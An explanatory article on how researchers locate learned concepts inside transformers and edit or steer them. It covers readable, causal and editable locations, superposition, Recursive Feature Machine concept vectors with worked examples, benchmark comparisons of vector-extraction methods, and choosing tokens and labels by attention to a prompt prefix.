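# Locating a Learned Concept from a Neural Network's Own Signals Before Editing It

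## What it means to say where a concept is stored

Training adjusts a neural network's weights, which are millions or billions of numbers, until its outputs fit the example data. No programmer assigns a place to a particular fact, mood or artistic style. Anyone who later wants to correct a fact, or remove a painter's style from an image generator, has to find out where in the network a change would have that effect. The usual approach is to locate and then edit. A locating method scores parts of the network by their supposed role in the concept, and an edit changes the parts that score highest. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) organizes more than 200 papers on language models around this sequence.

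In this field, a concept is anything the network has learned that an edit may target. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on the internal workings of neural networks, defines a concept as a reusable unit of information, recognisable across contexts, that need not match any category people have a word for. Most research, however, concerns concepts with names.

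### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models, and many image generators, are transformers. A transformer language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of blocks; the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, a model from Meta that appears in many of these experiments, has 32. The vector for a given token at a given block is the activation there. A block has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and both add to the vector they receive instead of replacing it:

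activation after the block = activation before it + attention output + MLP output

A late activation is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything that earlier blocks have added. The model computes probabilities for the next token from the last token's final activation. It is reasonable to look for a concept's location because a researcher can remove or alter one term of this sum and see how that affects the output.

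Attention moves information between tokens through several heads that work in parallel. For each token, a head computes an attention weight for that token and every earlier one, and these weights add up to 1. It also computes a value vector from each of those tokens, which holds the content to pass along. The head's output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its attention weight. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) warn in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that the weights alone leave out the size of the vectors they multiply. For example, a weight of 0.6 on a value vector of length 0.1 contributes a signal of length 0.06, while a weight of 0.1 on a value vector of length 5 contributes a signal of length 0.5, about eight times as large.

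The MLP works on each token separately. Its first weight matrix compares the activation with a large set of patterns, and a nonlinear function turns each comparison into a number, the activity of one neuron. The second matrix multiplies each neuron's activity by a vector of output weights and adds up the results. So each neuron has input weights, which determine when it responds, and output weights, which determine what it adds to the activation. Many researchers therefore treat the MLP as a kind of lookup table.

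A gradient measures, for each number in some part of the network, how much a chosen output would change if that number rose slightly. Training uses gradients to adjust the weights, and several locating methods use them to measure how sensitive a concept is to each place in the network.

### One concept, from prompt to test

Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, use the fear of marriage as an example. They ask a model for its thoughts on each of 400 general statements, such as "Life is what you make of it". Half of the prompts begin with a prefix, a sentence telling the model to personify someone who is afraid of marriage. The other half have no prefix.

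The researchers record the model's activations at every block as it processes these prompts. They also record the total attention weight that the few tokens at the end of every prompt place on the prefix. They use this attention as their internal signal, reasoning that if a token attends heavily to the prefix at some block, the concept is probably active in that token's activation there. To score each block, they count how often, across heads and prompts, a statistical test finds more attention to the prefix than chance would produce. They then use the activations at each block to fit a concept vector, a direction along which activations shift as the concept becomes stronger.

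The edit is simple. At the chosen blocks, while the model runs, they replace each activation *h* with

*h* + *εv*

where *v* is the concept vector and *ε* a number, typically between −1 and 1. With a suitable positive *ε* the model answers an ordinary question, with no prefix in sight, as a person who dreads marriage would. A negative *ε* suppresses the concept.

The edited model needs to be tested both for whether its answers now express a fear of marriage and for whether it can still do arithmetic, because a push strong enough to produce the fear may damage the arithmetic. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) uses both kinds of test to choose where to edit. Its experiments on safety, sentiment and politeness try nine blocks, at 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of the model's depth, in combination with different strengths. Among the combinations that keep at least 80% of the unedited model's general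 score, it selects the one with the highest concept score. That threshold is fairly permissive, and a stricter one could easily change which block comes out best.

Steering means adding a concept vector during a run. It leaves the weights unchanged, and the effect ends when the addition stops. A weight edit changes the network itself, either by using a formula to compute new values for a chosen matrix or by fine-tuning (further training) only chosen weights. To make the fear of marriage permanent, one might fine-tune only the highest-scoring blocks until the model shows the fear without the added vector. Steering and weight edits may succeed in different places, because steering changes what passes through a block and a weight edit changes what the block does with it.

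### Readable, causal and editable locations

Papers on where language models store knowledge seem to contradict one another. A survey from August 2026 attributes part of the disagreement to the question itself, which conflates three properties. A place is a readable location for a concept if someone can decode the concept from it, usually with a probe, a small predictor that takes activations as input. It is a causal location if an intervention there changes how the concept shows in the model's behaviour. It is an editable location if a weight edit confined to it can change the concept while leaving the rest intact. Evidence for one of these properties is not evidence for the others, although papers often treat it as such.

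*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) shows that a model can use a concept at a location where probes read it poorly, and that probes can read a concept well where changing the activations has no effect. Huang and Chang trained a vision transformer with 12 blocks to count the shapes in simple images, which it learned to do without error from one to ten. Such a model treats patches of the image as tokens and has one extra token that gathers a summary for the final answer. Suppose one image contains shapes A and B, and another contains only A. When Huang and Chang copied the activation for shape A from the first image's run into the second's, at the middle blocks, the model's answer changed from 1 to 2, even though A looks the same in both images. The activation was therefore a causal location for the count, yet probes on the shape tokens at that depth recovered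 the count poorly. In the last blocks, probes read the count from the same kind of token with more than 90% accuracy, but copying the activations changed nothing. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that attention has by then stopped carrying the count to the summary token, so the model no longer uses the count that remains on the shape tokens. The task is artificial, but the pattern held over 20 pairs of images.

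A larger test on language models points the same way, though less conclusively. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) examined Pythia, a family of open models with saved copies from different stages of training, at six sizes and eight stages. Probes read the target variable almost perfectly at every size and stage. Xun then pushed the activations along the probe's direction and compared the effect with that of random pushes of the same size. In 43 of the 48 combinations there was no clear difference; in four early ones the push made the answers worse, and in one it helped. The best direction for reading a variable may be a poor one for changing it, so these results do not show that steering cannot work in these models, and Xun does not claim that they do. The probes may also have picked up a surface difference between the prompts, since they were nearly perfect after 1,000 of 143,000 training steps,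 when the larger models' own answers were barely better than guesses.

In some models, the locations where a concept can be read are also where changing it affects the model's predictions. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) looked for directions that link a term to the broader category above it. In Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, these directions worked fairly well both for reading the category and for changing the model's predictions. In Qwen3 14B, they often worked reasonably well for reading the category but had only a weak effect on the predictions.

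Finding that a place has a causal role is also not a reliable guide to where an edit will work. Causal tracing corrupts an input, then restores one internal state at a time to see which restores the right answer. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues changed facts by editing weights away from the place that causal tracing indicated. A successful edit is likewise weak evidence of where the concept was stored before the edit. To support a claim about that, the same edit has to work better at the chosen place than at other places.

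### Units and budgets

A claim about where a concept is stored has to specify a unit and a budget. The unit may be neurons, heads, whole blocks or directions in activation space, and a claim that leaves it out has no definite meaning. The budget limits how many units the locating method may select or how large a change the edit may make. Without a budget, the method could select the whole network, which trivially contains every concept. Setting one makes the claim testable, for example by comparing an edit to ten heads out of a thousand with the same edit to ten others drawn at random. A budget of ten heads is hardly comparable to a budget of ten neurons.

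Whether a concept looks compact can depend on the choice of unit. A single neuron often responds to several seemingly unrelated concepts, which makes neurons a less obvious choice than they would be if each responded to only one. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features share neurons. A feature is whatever in the activations corresponds to a concept.

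Suppose two neurons represent three features, with directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which lie 120 degrees apart in the plane of the neurons' activities. When only the second feature is active, at strength 1, both neurons change, and each also changes for at least one other feature. Multiplying the two activities by the corresponding numbers of the second direction and adding the results gives about 1. The same calculation with either of the other directions gives about −0.5. The second feature is therefore spread over both neurons, but one can still read it off along a single direction. The −0.5 is interference, which arises because three features share two neurons. A space with thousands of dimensions can hold far more directions than it has dimensions, with much smaller overlaps between them.

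One researcher who ranks neurons may report that the fear of marriage is scattered across a block, while another who fits a concept vector reports a single direction in the same block, and both can be right. Barez and colleagues caution that superposition is still a hypothesis about large language models, since neurons with mixed responses can also arise when a network has enough neurons to give each concept its own. They add that a direction steering a concept may not be the only one that can. For example, researchers have found a direction that controls refusal, a model's habit of declining dangerous requests, but the model may encode refusal in other ways, across several blocks, that nobody has identified.

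### Storage and routing

A network's activations last only for a single run, but its weights remain afterwards. A learned concept must therefore be in the weights in some form, and activations can only carry it from one place to another. Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, gives an idealised example in which a model continues "Michael Jordan plays". An attention head copies the feature for "Michael" to the token "Jordan". An MLP there combines the two names into a feature for the man, and its output weights add features such as "plays basketball". Another head carries these to the token "plays", and the model predicts "basketball". The attention heads do the routing between tokens, while the storage is in the MLP's weights, which link the man to the sport even when the model is processing unrelated text such as a cake recipe. Beckmann notes that this still holds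 under superposition, because a weight matrix can link directions as well as individual neurons.

Barez and colleagues give the common picture that attention mainly routes information and MLPs often retrieve facts. MLPs can hold facts. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) reports small transformers that recall facts from MLPs built or trained to store them, with over 99% accuracy on a measure meant to rule out memorisation in the attention weights. But the experimenters had to alter the architecture to get this result, for instance by removing the connections that carry the running sum forward.

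A transformer can store facts outside the MLP it needs to recall them. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained a one-block transformer on invented facts, each linking a subject to an attribute through a relation such as birthplace. The facts ended up in the subjects' starting vectors, each roughly a sum of that subject's attributes, and the MLP only picked out the attribute asked for. When the researchers froze the MLP and suitably reset the starting vectors for an entirely new set of facts, the model still answered correctly. Disabling the MLP would presumably make recall collapse, so an experimenter might well conclude that it stored the facts, though it held none of them. It is not known how far this applies to large models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), which compares GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and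 DeepSeek models, concludes that where facts are stored may vary with the architecture.

Davarmanesh and colleagues say their block scores show where a model stores a concept's features. But in the fear of marriage example, the prefix put the concept into the prompt. Attention to the prefix measures how strongly later tokens draw on it, so it is a routing signal. This signal may be an excellent guide to where steering will work, since steering also acts on activations. Whatever the model has learned about people who fear marriage is in its weights, possibly in blocks where the closing tokens don't attend especially strongly to the prefix.

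A more basic worry, for both storage and routing, is that a locating method nearly always returns something. Some block has the highest score even if all the scores are noise, and a predictor fitted to activations yields a direction even if the labels are meaningless, which is one way probes produce artefacts. An edit at the reported place may then work for reasons that have little to do with the report, perhaps because the same edit would have worked almost anywhere. So it can be unclear whether a locating method found structure that was already in the network or created the structure it reports.

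## Finding a concept's direction from the gradients of a trained predictor

The simplest way to find a concept vector is to average a block's activations over prompts that evoke the concept and subtract the average over prompts that do not. This difference in means works well if the concept shifts every activation in roughly the same way. If the concept pushes some activations up along a direction and others down, the shifts cancel and the subtraction finds nothing. *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that can find the direction even then, by training a flexible predictor to recognise the concept from activations and then finding the directions the predictor is most sensitive to.

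### From labelled prompts to a vector

The method starts with prompts labelled 1 if they contain the concept and 0 if they do not. To separate Isaac Newton, the physicist, from Cam Newton, an American football player, the researchers took sentences from the Wikipedia articles on both men. They put the question "Is the following fact about Isaac Newton?" before each sentence and labelled the sentences about the physicist 1. They ran each prompt through the language model and recorded the last token's activation at every block. As few as 64 labelled prompts can be enough. The labels can also be graded, and the same procedure gave a direction for sentiment when the prompts were product reviews labelled with star ratings from 1 to 5.

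At each block they then fit a separate predictor, the Recursive Feature Machine (RFM). It relies on a kernel, a function that measures how similar two activations *x* and *z* are:

K(*x*, *z*) = exp(−√((*x* − *z*)ᵀ M (*x* − *z*)) / L)

The matrix M sets how much each direction counts towards the distance between *x* and *z*, and the number L sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. In the first round M is the identity matrix, so every direction counts equally. The predicted label for an activation is a weighted sum of its similarities to the *n* training activations:

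f(*x*) = α₁K(*x*, *x*₁) + … + αₙK(*x*, *x*ₙ)

Kernel ridge regression finds the weights in a single calculation, α = (K + μI)⁻¹*y*, where K is now the matrix of similarities between all pairs of training activations and *y* is the list of labels. The ridge term μ keeps the weights small, which keeps the predictor from fitting every unusual label.

The next step is to take the gradient of f with respect to the activation, at each training example. Multiplying the gradient by its own transpose gives a matrix, and averaging these matrices gives the average gradient outer product (AGOP):

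M = (1/*n*) Σ ∇f(*x*ᵢ) ∇f(*x*ᵢ)ᵀ

For any unit vector *v*, *v*ᵀM*v* is the average squared rate at which the prediction changes along *v*. The top eigenvector of M is the direction with the largest such average.

RFM puts the new M into the kernel and fits the predictor again, so differences along sensitive directions count for more in the second round and other differences count for less. Beaglehole and colleagues usually run eight rounds for detection and take the top eigenvector as the block's concept vector. With this kernel, every gradient is M multiplied by some other vector, so a direction that drops to zero weight can never regain weight.

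The gradient is that of the small predictor f, which the researchers fitted to at most a few thousand activations, not that of the language model. A large value in the AGOP for a direction therefore means that f's output depends strongly on the direction, not that the direction has a causal role in the language model.

### A worked example, and the missing sign

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and a concept's strength is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁². Take the eight points where x₁ is −2, −1, 1 or 2 and x₂ is −1 or 1, and suppose the predictor has learned f exactly. The concept's strength grows as x₁ moves away from zero in either direction, and x₂ has no effect.

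A linear fit finds no direction here because each point with x₁ = 2 has a partner at −2 with the same strength, so the best fit is flat, at 2.5. The difference in means also fails, because the four strong points and the four weak points both average to (0, 0). The gradient of f is (2x₁, 0). Its first entry is −4, −2, 2 or 4, and the average is zero.

The outer product of (2x₁, 0) with itself is [[4x₁², 0], [0, 0]]. Its top left entry is 16, 4, 4 or 16, which averages to 10, so the AGOP is

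[[10, 0], [0, 0]]

and the top eigenvector is (1, 0), which picks out x₁. If this matrix goes into the kernel, the distance between two points becomes √10 times their difference in x₁. Two points that differ only in x₂ then count as identical.

Squaring the gradients stops them from cancelling but also discards their sign. The gradients (4, 0) and (−4, 0) have the same outer product, and (1, 0) and (−1, 0) are both eigenvectors. Beaglehole and colleagues choose the sign that makes the activations' projections onto the vector correlate positively with the labels. In this example the correlation between x₁ and x₁² is exactly zero, so the rule cannot determine the sign. With real data the correlation would be slightly above or below zero, and the sign would be determined by sampling noise.

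Neither sign of the vector strengthens the concept at every point. Adding (1, 0) raises the concept's strength from 1 to 4 at x₁ = 1 but lowers it from 4 to 1 at x₁ = −2. So the AGOP can identify the right direction and still give a vector that doesn't reliably strengthen the concept.

For f = 3x₁, by comparison, the gradient is (3, 0) everywhere and the AGOP is [[9, 0], [0, 0]]. The top eigenvector is the same as for the parabola, but steering now works, since adding (1, 0) always raises the strength by 3. The average gradient distinguishes the two cases, because its squared component along the eigenvector is 9 out of 9 for the straight line and 0 out of 10 for the parabola. This would be an easy check to run before trusting a concept vector.

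### Where the idea comes from

The use of the AGOP here grew out of a theory of how neural networks learn. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, proposed that training drives each layer's weight matrix W towards a particular form:

WᵀW is proportional to the AGOP of the network with respect to that layer's input

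The left side describes how strongly the layer amplifies each direction of its input, so the claim is that a trained network amplifies the directions to which its output is most sensitive. If networks learn features this way, then computing another predictor's AGOP and feeding it back into that predictor should let it learn features too, and RFM does this for kernel methods.

To test the claim, the researchers trained networks with five hidden layers on 121 classification tasks. The median correlation between the two matrices was above 0.85. They started the first layer's weights near zero and subtracted the initial weights before comparing, which makes agreement easier to see. Their proofs cover special cases, such as networks trained one layer at a time from zero. The networks were also fully connected, with no attention. These results gave good reason to try RFM, but they are not evidence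 that an AGOP computed from Llama's activations matches anything in Llama's weights.

In another experiment by Radhakrishnan and colleagues, a network learned to detect lipstick in photographs of faces with 90.79% accuracy, but its AGOP pointed mainly to the eyes. Giving every face in the test set one person's lips lowered accuracy by only 3.66 points, while replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.22 points, to slightly above chance. The AGOP had correctly shown that the network relied on the eyes rather than on lipstick. A predictor fitted to activations could likewise rely on something that accompanies the concept in the training prompts, and the top eigenvector of its AGOP would then point to that instead of the concept.

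Later theory has clarified what the repeated refitting does, at least for a linear version of RFM. Cheng, Kiani and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines*, study inputs that vary equally in all directions. With unlimited data, the first update finds all the relevant directions, and later updates only change their weights. If *s* is the true strength of a direction and *w* its current weight, the next weight is

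√(ε + (*s* · *w* / (*w* + λ))²)

where λ is the ridge penalty and ε a small constant. Take λ = 0.5, ε = 0.0001 and three directions with strengths 1, 0.4 and 0, all starting at weight 1. After one update the weights are about 0.67, 0.27 and 0.01. After three they are about 0.53, 0.09 and 0.01. The contrast sharpens, but a weak direction that really does matter has nearly vanished.

The order of the directions never changes, so in this setting refitting does not change the top eigenvector. With a single concept label, a linear predictor has the same gradient everywhere, so the AGOP contains only the direction that ordinary regression finds. Any advantage of RFM over linear regression must therefore come from the curved kernel or from real activations varying far more in some directions than in others, neither of which this theory covers.

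Cheng and colleagues also show that with *n* examples in *d* dimensions, the error in the learned matrix shrinks in proportion to √(*d*/*n*), and that it does not build up from round to round even though each round reuses the same data. The bound is loose when data are scarce. For example, an activation in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers, so 400 prompts give √(*d*/*n*) ≈ 3.2. The real error may be much smaller if activations mostly vary along a few directions.

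Small datasets could also mislead in another way. Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* that when training data are sparse enough, the best classifier of a given size has a gradient at each training point that is a multiple of the point itself. If a predictor on activations behaved like that, its AGOP would be a weighted average of the matrices *x*ᵢ*x*ᵢᵀ, and the top eigenvector could reflect whatever all the activations have in common, whether or not it relates to the concept. Ordinary RFMs need not behave this way. Walker and colleagues had to build a variant that encourages it, and on tabular data this variant withstood adversarial changes better than RFM.

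### How well the directions detect concepts

To detect a concept, Beaglehole and colleagues either use a single block or combine all of them. In the combined version, they project each block's activation onto that block's concept vectors and train a second predictor on the combined list of resulting numbers. The table gives some of their results on Llama 3.1 8B. The first column is for HaluEval, where the task is to detect whether an answer to a question contains a hallucination, meaning invented content. The second column shows how well the directions learned there work on more general text. FAVA also tests detection of hallucinations, AgentHarm tests detection of harmful requests, and ToxicChat tests detection of toxic ones. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of true cases found, and its maximum is 1.

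| Detector | HaluEval | HaluEval, general | FAVA | AgentHarm (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFM, best block | 91.6% | 82.0% | 63.9% | 0.814 | 0.566 |
| Linear regression, best block | 92.0% | 78.6% | 62.6% | 0.783 | 0.648 |
| Logistic regression, best block | 92.8% | 71.0% | 57.8% | 0.564 | 0.609 |
| RFM, all blocks | 93.8% | 83.7% | 68.4% | 0.689 | 0.722 |
| Linear regression, all blocks | 92.9% | 84.0% | 66.1% | 0.798 | 0.687 |
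| Logistic regression, all blocks | 93.5% | 81.8% | 61.4% | 0.720 | 0.682 |

With all blocks, RFM reaches 93.8% on HaluEval, logistic regression 93.5%, and linear regression 92.9%. The difference between RFM and logistic regression is three answers in a thousand. The best single-block logistic probe reaches 92.8%, and RFM on a single block does worse than both linear methods.

In the worked example, a linear method learned nothing, while the AGOP recovered the direction exactly. On HaluEval, however, a linear probe detects hallucination almost as well as RFM does. RFM's small gain seems to come from finding better directions rather than from combining them nonlinearly. RFM directions combined by linear regression reach 93.7%, while linear directions combined by RFM stay at 92.9%.

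The activations could still have nonlinear structure. A kernel may miss a complicated pattern if it has too few examples, and scores above 93% leave little room for improvement. RFM does better relative to the linear probes when directions from a single block have to transfer to general text, scoring 82.0% against their 78.6% and 71.0%. On AgentHarm with the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.3, the best-block scores are 0.850 for RFM, 0.731 for logistic regression and 0.669 for linear regression. However, the single-block ranking is reversed on ToxicChat with the smaller model, and the FAVA results vary by about four points between random splits of the data. Overall, this is fairly weak evidence for strongly nonlinear concepts.

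All these scores show where a concept can be read. Control tasks, in which probes learn arbitrary labels, test how far a probe's accuracy reflects the language model rather than the probe's own learning. Equal scores also do not imply the same direction, since many directions can separate the same two groups of activations.

### A benchmark of 512 concepts

The 2025 paper supported its claims about steering mostly with examples and a few rated tests. In one test, the researchers steered two models to rewrite Python programs in JavaScript, and GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, rated the results. RFM did best of five methods for extracting a vector, and principal component analysis (PCA) produced no valid translations. The five methods scored about the same on translation between human languages.

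The work appeared in *Science* in 2026 under a new title, *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*. This group of researchers now commonly uses its benchmark of 512 concepts. Davarmanesh and colleagues, who reuse it, describe five classes of roughly 100 concepts each: fears, moods, personas, experts in a subject, and topophiles, people who love a particular place. The concepts include a fear of bacteria, a number theorist and a lover of Copenhagen.

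The researchers ask the steered model five questions for each concept, such as "What is the scariest thing in the world?", and request answers of 20 words or fewer. GPT-4o scores each answer 1 if it expresses the concept and 0 if it does not. For each question, they keep the best score across several steering strengths. A concept's score is the average over its five questions, and a class's score is the average over its concepts.

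Under the scoring rule, the resulting percentages are averages of question scores, although Davarmanesh and colleagues describe them as the share of concepts steered. A class would score 60% if every concept in it passed three out of five questions, even though no concept passed all five.

Keeping the best of several strengths also inflates the scores. If each strength had an independent 20% chance of producing a passing answer, at least one of six strengths would pass 74% of the time, and at least one of ten would pass 89%. Real attempts are not independent, so the effect is smaller, but someone using the model would have to choose a strength before seeing the answers. The benchmark measures whether a concept can be made to appear under favourable conditions, not how steering affects the model's other abilities. This is a reasonable way to compare methods if they all get the same number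 of tries.

### Five ways to extract the vector

Besides RFM and the difference in means, the usual methods are linear regression, logistic regression and PCA. The two regressions predict the label from the activation, and their weights serve as the concept vector. PCA pairs activations with and without the concept, subtracts them, and finds the direction along which these differences are largest.

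Anything that varies a lot can mislead PCA. In the worked example, if the points with x₁ = ±2 are positive and those with x₁ = ±1 are negative, the average squared difference between a random positive and a random negative is 5 along x₁ and 2 along x₂, so PCA happens to find the right direction. If x₂ took the values −2 and 2, the average along x₂ would be 8 and PCA would return x₂, which has nothing to do with the concept, while the AGOP would stay the same.

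Regression has a different weakness as a source of steering vectors. Suppose a concept shifts activations by (2, 1) on average, and that within each group the two coordinates vary independently, with variances of 16 and 1. Linear regression divides each shift by the variance, which gives a direction proportional to (0.125, 1). This direction separates the groups well because the second coordinate is much less noisy, but adding it to the activations hardly changes the first coordinate, where most of the shift occurs. A strong ridge penalty moves the direction towards the difference in means, so the result also depends on tuning. Beaglehole and colleagues make the same point with a drawing of two elongated clusters, and they consider it an open question why directions that detect concepts so often steer them too.

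Two comparisons from 2026 test these methods on larger sets of tasks. The first two columns below give the scores that Davarmanesh and colleagues report for Llama 3.1 8B on the 512 concepts, with yes-or-no labels. One column uses a fixed token near the end of the prompt, and the other uses a token chosen at each block by its attention to the prefix. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2026) is the source of the last two columns, which are averages over four models. Its 11 tasks include solving arithmetic problems step by step, translating, and refusing unsafe requests.

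| Method | 512 concepts, fixed token | 512 concepts, chosen token | 11 tasks, fixed strength | 11 tasks, varying strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFM | 49.3% | 78.2% | 66.2% | 79.3% |
| Difference in means | 42.1% | 74.4% | 66.6% | 76.4% |
| PCA | 40.9% | 73.8% | – | – |
| Logistic regression | 44.6% | 69.7% | 68.0% | 76.1% |
| Linear regression | 40.2% | 50.8% | – | – |
| Random direction | – | – | 28.8% | 61.9% |

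Although inventors of RFM co-wrote both comparisons, RFM does not always perform best. With a fixed steering strength on the 11 tasks, logistic regression outperforms it on all four models, and the difference in means outperforms it on three. The margins are small, mostly one to four points, and each task has 50 test prompts.

RFM does better when the strength varies with the input. *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*, UC San Diego's press release about the *Science* paper, lists adapting the steering to specific inputs among the next steps. Hsu and colleagues do this by computing the strength at each block and token from the activation, using a second vector trained on about ten examples of the desired output. With this change, RFM is best on three models and ties with logistic regression on the fourth.

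The worked example suggests a reason. When a concept's strength is x₁², adding a fixed amount of (1, 0) doesn't strengthen the concept at every point, but adding an amount proportional to x₁ does, because it raises positive values of x₁ and lowers negative ones, which increases x₁² either way. Varying the amount could therefore make edits work along directions where a concept behaves nonlinearly, which are the directions that RFM can find and linear methods can't.

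The results for random directions make this explanation hard to confirm. Random directions gain 33 points from the varying strength, compared with 13 for RFM, and reach 61.9%, not far below the 66.2% that RFM vectors reach with a fixed strength. Much of the steering success evidently comes from the trained rule for the strength, whatever the direction, so success with such a rule is poor evidence that the direction belongs to the concept. RFM directions differ more clearly from random ones when used to detect concepts. On Llama 3.1 8B, their detection accuracy averages 95.1% over all blocks, compared with 66.5% for random directions. But the difference is smaller at the best block for each task, where RFM reaches 99.1% and random directions reach 90.1%.

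On the 512 concepts, RFM leads in both columns, but its lead over the difference in means with the chosen token comes almost entirely from the experts class, where RFM scores 78.6% and the difference in means 61.0%. Over the other four classes, the two methods average 78.1% and 77.7%, and the difference in means is slightly ahead on fears. Linear regression is far behind on every class except moods, which all five methods steer almost perfectly.

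The choice of token matters more than the choice among most of these methods. For fears, the difference in means scores 5.9% with the fixed token used in the table and 72.5% with the token two places earlier in the same prompts. A researcher who tried only the fixed token might have concluded that the model has no usable direction for fear.

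## Choosing token, label and layer by attention to a prompt prefix

Every prompt in Llama 3.1's chat format ends with the same four tokens, which mark the start of the model's turn: an opening marker, the word "assistant", a closing marker and a newline. They come after everything the user wrote, so each can take up information from a prefix. Extracting concept vectors from these tokens means picking one of them at each block. With 32 blocks there are 4³² combinations, about 18 billion billion, far too many to test by steering.

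Davarmanesh and colleagues measure how active the concept is by a token's attention to the prefix. They use this attention to choose the token, grade the labels for training the predictor, and rank blocks for steering.

### The token

For a given block, let a(*t*, *p*) be the total attention weight that token *t* places on the prefix tokens in prompt *p*. The rule selects the token

*t*\* = argmaxₜ ( maxₚ a(*t*, *p*) )

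It finds each closing token's highest attention to the prefix in any prefixed prompt, and keeps the token for which this value is largest.

Suppose token A puts 0.30 of its attention on the prefix in one prompt and 0.10 in another, while token B puts 0.20 and 0.22. The rule picks A because its maximum is higher, although B has the higher mean (0.21 against 0.20). The real experiments use 200 prefixed prompts, and a single unusual one could decide the choice.

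Davarmanesh and colleagues also tried the mean. With RFM and yes-or-no labels, it scores 73.1% on the 512 concepts, against 78.2% for the maximum. Nearly all of the difference comes from the topophiles, where the maximum scores 77.9% and the mean 52.7%. Over the other four classes, both rules average about 78%. It is not clear why the choice matters so much for topophiles, and the results give little reason to prefer the maximum for other kinds of concept.

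The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B with RFM. As before, the percentages are average question scores. The first five columns use yes-or-no labels, and the last uses the graded labels described below.

| Class | Opening marker | "assistant" | Closing marker | Newline | Chosen by attention | Chosen by attention, graded labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fears | 74.5% | 9.3% | 10.3% | 12.1% | 72.7% | 91.5% |
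| Topophiles | 76.7% | 6.7% | 20.0% | 23.3% | 77.9% | 95.6% |
| Personas | 46.4% | 24.7% | 62.5% | 33.4% | 62.7% | 93.6% |
| Experts | 36.3% | 13.5% | 54.7% | 33.9% | 78.6% | 96.5% |
| Moods | 72.5% | 78.8% | 99.0% | 96.9% | 99.0% | 96.9% |
| Average | 61.3% | 26.6% | 49.3% | 39.9% | 78.2% | 94.8% |

Beaglehole and colleagues used the closing marker at every block, which gives the baseline of 49.3%. Switching to the opening marker would have raised the average to 61.3% without any new method. Using the best fixed token for each class would have raised it to 73.5%, but that requires knowing those tokens in advance. The attention rule reaches 78.2% without that knowledge. It clearly beats the best fixed token only for experts (78.6% against 54.7%), presumably because the best token for experts differs from block to block. For the other classes, the rule mainly avoids bad tokens.

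Some of the failures with a bad token are partly right. Steering towards a fear of bacteria with vectors from the closing marker produced a description of an endless nightmare filled with the model's own screams. With tokens chosen by attention, the output named tapeworms in contaminated water. Steering towards a number theorist produced a question about black holes with vectors from "assistant", and one about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function with tokens chosen by attention. The vectors from bad tokens seem to have captured fear or scientific curiosity in general, but not its object. That may be why moods, which need no object, score above 70% with every token.

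Davarmanesh and colleagues found that choosing the token by attention leads to better steering than the more obvious rule of choosing the token whose activation changes most when the prompt has a prefix. They measured this change by the length of the difference vector. They suggest that a prefix also changes activations in ways unrelated to the concept, for example by moving every later token to a later position.

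Other researchers have also found that steering is sensitive to the choice of token. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) kept the methods for building and adding vectors fixed and varied only the texts and tokens from which they read activations. Their tasks included making three models mention coffee or answer angrily. The average success rate was 47.6% when they read activations at the last token of a prompt asking for the behaviour, but 19.8% when they averaged activations over the tokens of an answer displaying it. They conclude that the most useful activations come from just before the model produces a behaviour, not from text in which the behaviour is already visible.

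They tested this explanation on tasks such as giving the antonym of a word, which the model has mostly finished once the answer appears. Vectors read just before the answer steered the model far better than vectors averaged over text that included it. In another test, they built vectors from prompts together with their answers, then removed the component along a direction found just before the answer. This lowered the success rate on Google's Gemma 2 9B from 52.1% to 30.5%.

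These results support reading the tokens of the closing header, which all precede the answer, but they do not explain the large differences among those tokens. In the table above, the newline, the last token before the answer, does worse than the opening marker three places earlier.

### Graded labels

A prefix need not affect every prompt equally. A person who fears snakes will probably mention them when asked about their greatest fear, but not when asked about the colour of the sky. With yes-or-no labels, the predictor has to treat both prompts as equally strong examples of the concept. Davarmanesh and colleagues therefore replace the label 1 with the chosen token's attention to the prefix:

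y(*p*) = a(*t*\*, *p*) if the prompt has the prefix, and 0 if it does not

In the example with tokens A and B, the two prefixed prompts get the labels 0.30 and 0.10 instead of 1 and 1.

This can completely change the vector. Suppose token A's activation has two numbers, x₁ and x₂. The first grows with the strength of the concept, while the second is 1 if the prompt has a prefix and 0 otherwise. The activations are (3, 1) and (1, 1) in two prompts with a prefix and (0, 0) in prompts without one. With the labels 1, 1 and 0, linear regression fits the data perfectly with f = x₂, so the concept vector is (0, 1), which is unrelated to the concept's strength. With the labels 0.30, 0.10 and 0, the perfect fit is f = 0.1x₁, and the vector is (1, 0).

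The example works because attention was proportional to the concept's strength, which may not be true in a real model. A token's attention weights add up to 1, so a long statement after the prefix could reduce attention to the prefix even if the concept were just as active. The labels would then partly measure the statement's length, and the concept vector could also encode length.

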